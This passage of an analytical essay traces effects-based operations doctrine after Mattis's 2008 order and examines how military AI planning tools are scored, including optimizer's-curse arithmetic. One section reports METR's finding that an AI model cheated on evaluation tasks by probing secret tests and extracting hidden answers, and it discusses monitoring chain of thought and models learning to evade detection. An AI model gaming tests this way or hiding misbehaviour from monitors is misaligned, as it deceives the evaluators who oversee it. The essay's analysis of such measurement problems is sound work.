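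A harder problem for the defenders is that little of EBO remains without ONA and SoSA. Carpenter and Andrews define it as understanding the strategic objective, looking broadly at what might achieve it, and linking tasks to the objective through their effects. Most staff officers would say they already do that. Colonel Tomislav Ruby, whose reply Gregor quotes, said that in practice they did not. He thought the older planning methods left a wide gap between the commander's intent and the tactical objectives, and that units carried out their plans without anyone continually comparing tactical success with strategic results. If he was right, EBO's remaining value lay in making staffs write down and check the link between tasks and objectives, which they usually took for granted.

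Several airmen also saw the order as an attack on their service, because EBO promised a larger role for aircraft and with it a larger share of the budget. Correll quotes Army colonel Gary Cheek, who reported that many senior Army leaders regarded the concept as another attempt by bombing enthusiasts "to line Air Force coffers at the expense of land forces". This rivalry explains some of the hostility on both sides, but it does not show who was right.

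Rivalry may explain the weakest passage in the guidance, where Mattis declared that precision fires alone had been ineffective in Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Kosovo is a strange example, since NATO got its main demands without a ground invasion. Carpenter and Andrews replied that no instrument of American power is ever used alone, so it is pointless to judge one that way. But they also wrote that EBO was the basis for the success of the air campaigns in 1991 and 1999, and if other pressures were always present, they could not be sure EBO deserved that credit.

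Advocates had a similar difficulty with the invasion of Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), an editorial published two months after the order, reports that airmen believed an effects-based approach could have helped prevent the debacle there by making planners decide what outcome they wanted. Four years earlier, Williams and Kendall had cited the same invasion as proof that the method wins wars. If advocates credit the method with the march to Baghdad and say that nobody used it for the aftermath, no result could count against it.

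### Rejecting prediction while keeping objectives

Mattis denied that anyone can accurately predict how complex systems will react. He also told commanders to link ways and means to achievable ends, and to assess periodically whether they were making progress. These instructions are hard to reconcile with his denial. For example, a commander who sends patrols to a market to get the shops reopened must believe that patrols make reopening more likely. If he then reports the reopened shops as progress towards a stable district, he is also relying on a belief about what makes districts stable.

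He could avoid the second belief by waiting until the end and checking directly whether the district is stable. But the purpose of assessment is to help him change his plan, and by then it would be too late to do so.

Mattis wanted operations guided by the commander's intent and "constant feedback loops", so that a force would act, see what happened and adjust. This needs much less foresight than ONA did, since the commander only has to notice whether things got better and judge whether his action was the reason. It works well when results come quickly and failures do little harm. A commander can try about 50 variations of a patrol in a year if each shows its effect within a week, but only two if each takes six months. A government deciding whether to invade a country gets only one attempt, so it has to predict the result.

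On the most charitable reading, Mattis opposed confident prediction but accepted rough guesses that commanders could revise. The word "accurately" in his text supports this reading. But the Air Force's manual took much the same position, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about who should make the guesses. Mattis trusted experienced commanders, while supporters of ONA wanted a staff with recorded evidence.

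Gregor, a political scientist, thought that relying on commanders had a serious drawback. When General McChrystal called for better assessment in Afghanistan in 2009, he also asked for more troops and warned that the mission could otherwise fail. Gregor asked how McChrystal could know, without sound measures, that the existing strategy was failing or that his own would work. He argued that a president can choose either a strategy with evidence behind it or a person with a good record, and that the critics of EBO had left only the second choice by rejecting the study of cause and effect.

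Gregor was right about the dilemma but probably too hopeful about the remedy. He believed that if the military had developed proper measures, it could have used its experience in Iraqi and Afghan villages to find courses of action with a good probability of success. But staffs in those wars collected unreliable figures, and more data of that kind would not have helped. The concept's defenders in 2009 also disagreed about which part was worth defending. Gregor wanted to save ONA, whereas Carpenter and Andrews wanted to separate it from EBO and let it "sink or swim".

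### Assessment and design after the order

Mushen and Schroden argue that the order went further than Mattis intended. He had wanted to keep effects for targeting, but his language was so forceful that it ended a whole approach to planning and assessment, with little to replace it. They think the resulting gap in doctrine did the most damage in Afghanistan. In Iraq, violence fell sharply in 2008 and Washington lost interest in assessments soon after.

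Their own account suggests that the order was only part of the cause. When Schroden visited the coalition's headquarters in Kabul in October 2008, he found analysts building mathematical models of the insurgency but no formal assessment group or process. The order was only two months old, too recent to have caused this, and it did not bind a NATO headquarters. The coalition adopted weighted averages in 2009, but some staffs in Iraq had already used them while EBO was still in favour. Staffs lacked an approved alternative, and the Joint Staff did not issue its handbook on assessment until 2011.

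The Army's main alternative for planning was called design. Before choosing a course of action, a commander and his staff discuss what the problem is, and they return to the question as they learn more. In his guidance, Mattis recommended two Army publications that taught versions of it. According to Gregor, the Army had developed design from an Israeli method, Systemic Operational Design, which drew on systems theory, Soviet military thought and postmodern French philosophy. This origin was awkward because Mattis had used Matthews's study of the Lebanon war against EBO, and Matthews traced some of the baffling language in Israeli orders to the same method.

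Design avoids some of EBO's faults because it requires no database and puts the commander at the center of the discussion. Papanastasiou judged it the better approach for complex conflicts but recommended that the Army add selected parts of the effects-based approach. However, a staff can discuss a problem well and still not know whether its actions are working. Gregor complained that design left each command to invent its own measures and gave no method for collecting or interpreting evidence, so one headquarters could not build on another's experience. The Army's 2010 manual included both a chapter on design and the weighted-average framework that Schroden attacked.

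### Where effects survived

The word "effects" had spread through joint doctrine before Mattis arrived. Carpenter and Andrews counted no uses of it in the 1995 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the main planning manual, three in 2002 and 124 in December 2006. They took this as "EBO in everything but name". Mattis thought the same manual contained very little of the original concept. Both views could be right, because planners can use the word often without claiming that they can predict effects.

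Adams (2020) observed that joint doctrine and most of the services had dropped EBO, but that effects remained one of the elements of operational design, the ideas joint planners use to frame a campaign. Effects were still on that list in the December 2020 edition of the planning manual. Joint targeting doctrine also kept "effects-based" among its principles, which fits the exemption Mattis had made for targeting.

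The Air Force also kept the concept, under NATO's more modest name. Correll described a new manual, due in 2013, in which the service presented the effects-based approach as "a way of thinking" that requires no particular strategy. The approach allows attrition and annihilation, which might surprise a reader of the 1990s literature. It was still in the manual's November 2016 edition.

Within NATO, the approach had stalled by early 2009. Carpenter and Andrews blamed France, which they said opposed it because it would draw the alliance into work beyond its traditional military role. Joseph Soeters, a Dutch researcher who visited the Kabul headquarters that January, found many commanders unconvinced that thinking in effects was useful. NATO gradually replaced the label with "comprehensive approach", but its planning directive, first issued in 2010 and revised in 2013 and 2021, kept much of the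 method. Planners still analyzed PMESII systems and worked back from effects to actions.

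## How planning software is scored today

In the US Air Force's latest planning experiments, software takes a list of possible effects, ranks the weapons or other means best suited to each, and adds any support they need, such as refuelling or jamming. Effects-based planning in 2005 followed a similar order. But the influence-net planners of that time ranked plans by the estimated probability of a desired effect, whereas the Air Force scores its new tools mainly on how fast they produce plans and how many of the plans are valid.

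### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The experiments began in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, several companies and a team of military programmers build a tool for one step of battle management, usually in about two weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with those of crews working without the tool. The Air Force said the first tools were seven times as fast as people, without making more mistakes.

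The second experiment, in July 2025, tested tools for choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, were about as accurate as human crews and offered 30 times as many options. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the department said a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

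Officials and reporters have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude said that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put this at 400 times faster per plan. The software finished its whole batch 120 times faster than the staff finished theirs. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, describing recommendations as "16-fold faster".

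The 400-fold figure also leaves out the time people need to check the plans. Claude said not all of the software's plans would work and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, ten plans would take just over 20 minutes, and the software's speed advantage per plan would shrink from 400-fold to less than threefold.

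In September 2025 the third experiment moved from choosing weapons to writing courses of action. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The American, Canadian and British crews typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

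Henley reports a comparison between the best of several tools and typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but she does not give the other tools' scores. She also does not explain who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew might have scored those plans more kindly or more harshly. An experiment can avoid this by hiding where each plan came from. The phrase "Turing-test-like" in the full title of *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), which covers an earlier planner called CADET, suggests this approach.

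Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and people forgot or misremembered some of it. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 per cent score had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The human score of 48 per cent therefore probably reflects the test conditions more than the ability of a normal planning staff. Real emergencies can also be rushed and unfamiliar, though, and software that can retrieve every missile's performance data would help in one.

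Claude's example of a subtle error involved weather, which the third experiment did not fully simulate. Staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. So the 97 per cent may be weak evidence of whether the tools had stopped making that kind of mistake.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three steps, from identifying possible actions to writing the full plan, in a larger experiment called MASH. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. Some of the improvement may have come from the team's week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still going on and that early trends showed faster decisions. He gave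 no figures for validity. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that the next DASH collected data on operator workload, but the article gives no figures for speed or validity.

### Thunderforge and SCEPTER

Much less is public about software for larger plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine Scale's software agents with a Microsoft language model and a software platform from Anduril, a defence company. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. No public evaluation of Thunderforge seems to exist, so outsiders don't know what score it has to achieve or whether it has achieved it.

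DARPA has described how it plans to judge SCEPTER, a programme to produce strategies that can compete with those of human planners. The software searches simplified copies of military simulators. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the software can explore scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real-time speed. A few of the best plans then go to detailed simulators and human reviewers. Aaron Kofford, a DARPA programme manager, said in Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) that military planners would ultimately judge whether the results helped them.

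The speed figures measure the search, not the quality of the plans it finds. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, says its $4 million first phase showed that its approach worked, and DARPA has given it $9.9 million for a second. The agency was presumably satisfied, but no comparison of SCEPTER's plans with human ones appears to be public.

A related 2025 DARPA project aims to speed up the simulations themselves. Simulators can take three hours or more to play out one hour of fighting, which is far too slow for testing 100,000 candidate plans. DARPA therefore asked companies for "reduced-order models", simplified copies that run many times faster than real time. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the main measures for these models as speed, the number of units they can handle, and accuracy compared with the original simulation.

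### Language models and formulas

Researchers outside these programmes have published more detail. An early example, *COA-GPT* (2024), had a language model write plans and ran them in the engine of the video game StarCraft II. Each unit followed its initial order for the whole run, so the software could not adjust a plan during a fight.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, divided planning among several language-model agents that find routes, assess the situation and coordinate the units. In a combat simulator, their system improved mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. They also built a simulated enemy that predicts where important units will go and moves its defences and fire to meet them. It raised the average "suppression rate" by 31.8 per cent over a conventional checker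 that follows fixed rules. Huang and colleagues argue that an enemy on a fixed script turns a simulation into target practice. That criticism is fair, though a tougher simulated enemy isn't necessarily more realistic.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, used formulas to score plans for two sides, Blue and Red, in 50 invented scenarios:

quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

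Blue's advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) ÷ 4

An advantage of 0.5 means the two plans are equally good. Blue's average advantage was 0.516 when Red used one randomly generated plan. It fell to 0.485 when Red generated eight plans and kept the highest-quality one, and to 0.479 when Red generated 16. In a simple combat calculation, Blue's share of wins dropped from 92 to 82 per cent when Red chose from eight plans. Vidra and colleagues conclude that a plan can look stronger than it is if the evaluator tests it against only one response.

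That advice is sensible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. The formula scores each plan separately, so Red's highest-scoring plan does not have to exploit any weakness in Blue's. The combat calculation then scales each side's strength by its plan's quality score and by a score for following Army doctrine, so it is not an independent check on plan quality.

Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own software. It included a setting that described the scenario in terms more or less favourable to Blue, but the program stored the setting without using it to write the plans. Changing it therefore had no effect on the scores, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the planner was robust to wording. Vidra and colleagues present the benchmark only as a research tool, and the planners they tested chose at random, without a language model.

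Other researchers score software on whether it follows the rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) put 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations to 21 commercial language models, and reported critical gaps. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Newer models released since then may do better or worse.

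A commander should reject an unlawful plan even if it would win, but obeying the law does not guarantee that a plan will succeed.

### What each score measures

A score can describe the plan that the software wrote, how well a force carried it out, or how the adversary changed as a result. Sorted this way, the scores look like this:

| Evaluation | Score | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
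| DASH 2 and 3 | Speed, number and validity of options | Human crews | Planner's output |
| MASH | Taskings finished in an hour | The same crew a week earlier | Output of crew and software together |
| SCEPTER | Results in simulators; reviewers' opinions | Human planners (no public results) | Change in a simulated adversary; planner's output |
| DARPA's fast simulators | Speed, scale and accuracy | The original simulation | Output of the forecasting software |
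| Huang and colleagues | Mission success | A language model planning in one step | Change in a simulated battle, including the adversary |
| Huang and colleagues | Operational cost | The same | Simulated execution |
| Vidra and colleagues | Quality, doctrine and calculated wins | Other ways of choosing a plan | Planner's output |
| Johns and colleagues | Answers and refusals under military rules | 21 language models | Model's output |
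| Drinkall | Choice of civilian targets and tolerance of civilian deaths | Three language models | Model's output |

None of these scores measures a change in a real adversary. The program used by Vidra and colleagues calculates a winner from the scores the plan already has, without playing out the plan's actions, so its wins are not simulator results.

Most of these scores are closer to measures of performance than to measures of effectiveness, because they show how well the software writes plans. An officer who wants to speed up a slow headquarters could fairly call the time saved a measure of effectiveness, but the commander would still need another measure for the effect on the enemy.

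### What a simulated victory shows

A simulator can provide a proper measure of effectiveness for a simulated enemy. In a simulation of the airfield case, the staff could count enemy attack flights before and after a raid on the runway. They could then rerun the same week without the raid and subtract one count from the other, which they cannot do in a real war.

A simulation's result holds only under the simulator's rules. If a programmer sets the enemy's army to halt once it has lost 30 per cent of its vehicles, every plan that destroys 30 per cent will stop the simulated army. The real army might halt at 10 per cent or keep going at 50, and the simulation cannot show which.

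Marco Pravia of BAE Systems, another SCEPTER contractor, told Breaking Defense that people have spent decades refining many of the military's simulators. Many use detailed data on real weapons, so a planner has some reason to trust them on a missile's range, but much less reason to trust them on whether a government will negotiate. DARPA nevertheless told bidders on its fast-simulator project that they could include models of morale, civilian sentiment and influence operations.

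A copy of a simulator adds a second source of error:

copy's error = (copy's forecast − simulator's forecast) + (simulator's forecast − real result)

Suppose the copy predicts that the enemy's advance will stop after 10 days, the original simulator predicts 11, and in the war it stops after 20. The copy does well on DARPA's measure because it is within one day of the simulator, even though a commander who relied on it would be wrong by ten days.

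One bidder asked DARPA what "ground truth" it would provide for validation, such as historical scenarios. The agency replied that it would supply plans together with verdicts from "trusted analysis cells", its existing source of simulated results. This is a reasonable way to test whether software reproduces the cells' verdicts, but it does not test whether those verdicts are right about war. No public study seems to compare the forecasts of any of these planning tools with the outcome of a real operation.

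### Whether speed and validity are the right things to test first

The developers have good reason to start with speed and validity. Checking validity removes plans that would fail whatever the enemy does, such as one that sends an aircraft without enough fuel. It also gives programmers an answer within hours, whereas testing real effects would require a war. Speed matters most when a target may move in ten minutes. Ohlund adds that having many plans keeps options open as the situation changes, even though the crew carries out only a few.

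They have also been fairly careful in their claims. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the third experiment's tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Claude said that two weeks is too short to build in every check, and that a system for real use would take longer.

Some of the arguments against relying on these scores come from people who build planners. Vidra and colleagues warn that their own measures may reward plans that experts would reject. Huang and colleagues object that a plan can seem reasonable and still fail against an enemy who reacts. Their objection also applies to validity scores, since a plan may use suitable weapons, carry enough fuel and arrive on time, but attack an airfield that the enemy no longer needs.

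Software can have a higher validity score than a human crew and still produce a smaller share of plans that would work. Suppose that one in ten of the software's valid plans would stop the enemy's aircraft, compared with one in four of the crew's. At the validity scores from the third DASH experiment, 9.7 per cent of all the software's plans would work, compared with 12 per cent of the crew's. The software could still produce more working plans by writing far more plans in total. If it wrote 100 while the crew wrote three, nine or ten of the software's plans would work, and probably none of the crew's would.

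The commander would then have to find those nine or ten among the 97 valid plans. The validity score would not help him, since all 97 passed, so he would need a reliable forecast of what the enemy will do.

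## What happens when a planner optimises its measure

A commander with 97 valid plans could ask software to predict how each would affect the enemy, and carry out the one with the best prediction. In an ordinary assessment, a staff chooses a plan for other reasons and checks it by counting enemy attack flights after a raid, and a mistake in the count is as likely to make the plan look worse as better. When the software chooses a plan by its predicted count, a mistake that favours a plan also makes the software more likely to choose it.

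### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose that

score = true value + error

and that the true value and the error are independent, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average plan is then worth 0, and a plan worth 2 is better than about 98 per cent of the others. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan of ten scores about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.2. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The top plan is therefore worth only 1.1.

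| Plans scored | Average score of the top plan | Its average true value | Average true value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching more plans is worthwhile here, since the top-scoring plan of 1,000 is worth twice as much as the top-scoring plan of ten. But the score also overstates the plan's worth by twice as much, which matters if the commander uses it to decide whether to attack at all. If he will attack only with a plan worth at least 3, he won't attack after searching ten plans, because the top score is usually below 3. After searching 1,000, the top score is about 4.6, so he attacks with a plan worth 2.3.

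Using a more accurate measure can help more than searching through more plans. If the measure's error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 10, but its true value is about 1.0. The commander would do slightly better by scoring only ten plans with the more accurate measure.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it does not depend on bell curves. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the plan the software chose with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan's score is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is at least as large as the best plan's. If each plan's score is right on average, the best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error averages zero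 or more.

The overstatement is smaller when the plans differ more. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, the true values of three plans are one standard deviation of error apart. The software picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time, but the top score still overstates the chosen plan's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler originally published a figure of 0.22, which they attributed to an error in their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

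The scores of plans run in the same simulator share many errors. If the simulator overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. Smith and Winkler expected such shared errors to reduce the disappointment that comes from selection, but the commander would still be too optimistic about whichever plan he chose. Other errors favour one type of plan. If the simulated enemy army always halts after losing 30 per cent of its vehicles, a search will keep finding plans for destroying vehicles. An evolutionary search like Haider and Levis's also keeps whatever raised the score, even when the increase came from an error in the simulator.

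### Rare but very large errors

In the table, more search always produces a better plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this may not hold when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. They considered only options that score above a threshold, and raised the threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of those options eventually returns to the average for all options, and the gain from searching vanishes. This happens because very high scores come from huge errors far more often than from superb plans. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold.

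Software faults can produce errors of this kind. Suppose one plan in 1,000 happens to trigger a fault in the simulator, such as aircraft that never run out of fuel, and the fault adds 20 to the plan's score. The chance that at least one plan triggers the fault is 1 per cent among ten plans, but 63 per cent among 1,000. If exactly one does, the software will choose it, and on average it will be worth no more than a plan picked at random. Averaged over all cases, the top plan of 1,000 is worth about 0.97, compared with 1.08 for the top plan of ten, so the longer search gives a slightly worse result.

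Kwa and colleagues wrote about language models, which developers often train with a second model that scores their answers. The scores from the two scoring models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, so the worst case may be uncommon for such models. No comparable test of a military simulator seems to be public. Kwa and colleagues' results on thresholds also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which they think is often untrue in practice.

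### Acting on the indicator

A score can also measure the wrong thing exactly, in which case better data will not help. Kwa and colleagues mention a program trained to play a racing video game. It got a high score but never finished the course.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, met a version of this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test or use a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task the model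 hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
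| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was a less neutral compromise than it looks. METR relied instead on other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

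The tasks had rules, so METR could read what the model had done and decide that some of it was cheating. Military staffs would find this harder. Suppose planning software is scored on the number of enemy attack flights that radar tracks over the front in the next seven days. It might schedule a raid just before a cloudy week, when the enemy flies less anyway, or propose an attack on a distant town to draw the enemy's aircraft away from the front. Both plans would lower the count, but the first achieves nothing, and the second may be a clever diversion or a disaster for the town. The staff would have to go back to what the commander wanted to tell which, because the count does not include it.

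People exploit measures too, as the body counts in Vietnam showed. But a lieutenant who inflates a count usually knows he is doing so, and another officer may report him. A program that searches thousands of plans can find one that scores well without achieving the objective, even though nobody intended to cheat, and that plan may look ordinary.

### An enemy who learns what the planner scores

In war, the enemy can also change the data behind the score. Suppose the software ranks airfields by the number of aircraft in overhead images. The enemy hides 20 real aircraft in a wood beside a motorway and puts 30 dummies on a disused airfield. The software ranks the disused airfield first, bombers destroy the dummies, and the next images show 30 fewer aircraft. The deception spoils both the choice of target and the assessment of the raid, because both rely on overhead images.

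Decoys fooled human staffs long before planning software existed, but a program that always applies the same rule is easier to study than a staff whose members disagree and change jobs. The enemy can note which decoys attract bombs and build more of them. If the enemy gets a copy of the software, they can test their decoys on it before using them.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that militaries have an incentive to feed these systems as much data as possible, including commercial and public information. More data makes the systems more useful, but also more exposed to an opponent who could add synthetic images or forged documents. The article also describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The account does not suggest that anyone had planted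 false data, so systems that combine many sources can evidently mislead analysts without an enemy's help.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once an alliance depends on the systems to see, decide and act. That seems right about data and networks. Optimisation makes the consequences worse because the planner chooses the highest-scoring plan, so an enemy may need to corrupt very little to make it choose a bad one.

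Programmers can include a simulated enemy that reacts, as Huang and colleagues did, and this should remove plans that work only against a passive opponent. A simulated enemy cannot prepare the planner for a deception the programmers never thought to include.

### Results that arrive too late

Software can learn to correct a score if it can compare predictions with results. This helps during a war only if the results arrive before the software has made many more choices. In the fuel example, enemy flights would continue as usual for eight days after the bombers cut off all deliveries.

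Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that American forces, helped by AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, a force using a measure that takes eight days to respond would hit 8,000 targets before it could tell whether the first day's attacks had worked. It would then have to work out which of those strikes had produced any change in the measure.

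Early results can also mislead. DeWees (2018), in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, notes that the shock people feel just after a bomb falls may have turned to fear or anger a week later. Fear may persuade them to stop fighting, while anger tends to make them want revenge. A program that learned from the first day's reactions would count both outcomes as the same success.

Delayed results also bias a learning program towards actions whose results arrive quickly. The staff will know the morning after a raid whether the runway is shut, but freezing the oil director's bank accounts may take a year to affect the president, if it ever does. After a year of daily raids, the program would have more than 300 results for bombing and at most one for freezing the accounts. It might well learn to predict craters very accurately, and a commander who trusted its most reliable predictions would keep choosing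 bombs.

Even a plan's final result may not show whether its score was right. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. A plan with a 60 per cent chance of success fails 40 per cent of the time. A program that sharply lowered that plan's score after one failure might switch to a plan with a 30 per cent chance.

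### Whether better machines answer the objections of 2008

DeWees, then an Air Force captain and doctoral student, made an optimistic case for using AI to measure effects. He argued that when people are asked what effect an action had, they tend to answer an easier question, substituting the effect they wanted, the effect on a stereotyped enemy, or the immediate, local effect. He wrote that a program trained to detect fear in voices would not change its measure to send good news up the chain of command, and that it could follow reactions in more places, and for longer, than any staff.

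This would answer part of the complaint that EBO required knowledge nobody could get. Mattis also complained about the work of collecting that knowledge, which software can reduce. Pfaff cites a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that with AI, a fire-support team of 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War.

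But DeWees's argument works best when the measure stays separate from the planner. A program that only detects fear isn't rewarded for exaggerating it. If a second program searches for plans that produce the most detectable fear, it may find ones that frighten the people whose voices the sensors can pick up and enrage everyone else. Fear also doesn't determine what a ruler decides. He may be terrified of the bombing but even more afraid of what his own generals will do if he surrenders.

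CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those involving human interactions, for which accurate models are lacking. More computing power does not provide more cases to learn from. Even if the six conflicts Hosmer compared were a fair sample, six settlements out of six would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent, and further analysis of the same six cases would not narrow that range.

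Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, revives the Clausewitzian objection in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025). Each side reacts to the other, so nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty, and a model that learns from past wars may fail to predict unconventional enemy action. He still accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates can be useful. His argument gives good reason to distrust a confident score, but it also applies to human forecasts, because a commander who has learned from past wars can be surprised too.

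Another worry is that the software will change how people plan. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) argue that current AI fits most easily with the search for centres of gravity, because it is good at mapping networks and finding patterns. They fear that planners will gradually focus on what the system can represent and optimise, and lose practice in judging a situation for themselves. At the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, where they teach, they noticed that student teams following the standard procedure often converged quickly on similar plans. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions. They do not show that those conclusions were better, and the convergence came from templates, without any AI. Software that fills in the same templates faster could plausibly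 increase the convergence.

The war on Iran offers some early evidence, though it is hard to interpret. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and assemble strike packages. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed there again, even with AI's help. If he is right, the number of targets struck is another high measure of performance that was not matched by the intended effect. That would not show that the AI did harm, since the same campaign might have failed without it.

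Better machines weaken the 2008 objections about staff work and about physical networks, where planners can observe most of what matters. They have done little to improve predictions of what rulers will decide. Faster search may make these poor predictions more dangerous, since it can pick the most overrated plan from a million candidates instead of from three.

### Limiting what the software scores

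One possible safeguard is to let software score only closed systems, which Mattis exempted from his order. Engineers can calculate what will happen in such systems, and a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious.

It is hard to decide what is closed. The airfield's fuel supply looked closed until the transport officer found his lorries. A more practical test is whether the staff can check the result before the next important decision. They can check how many hours the runway stays shut, but not whether the president is willing to negotiate. A planner limited to results that pass this test could still do much useful work on routes, fuel and weapons. The commander would have to decide for himself whether shutting the runway was worth doing, and he might neglect the rest of the plan because only the easy part had a score.

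A second safeguard is to keep some measures out of the score and use them only as a check. METR praised OpenAI for doing something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. OpenAI monitors this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but does not train the model against it. If it did, the model might learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning while misbehaving just as often.

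In the airfield case, the software could choose plans by the predicted number of radar tracks, while the staff checked them against images of aircraft and reports from soldiers under attack. If the top plan of 1,000 scores 4.6, a second measure that is equally accurate and has independent errors will score it 2.3 on average, which is what it is worth. Reserving the second measure for checking makes the choice of plan slightly worse. If the software averaged both measures, the top plan would be worth about 2.6 instead of 2.3, but the staff would have no measure left to check it with.

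A check of this kind becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the staff keep sending plans back until one passes the second measure, that measure has become part of the target. METR has similarly written that it might become more concerned if later AI models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection.

### Ranges and corrected scores

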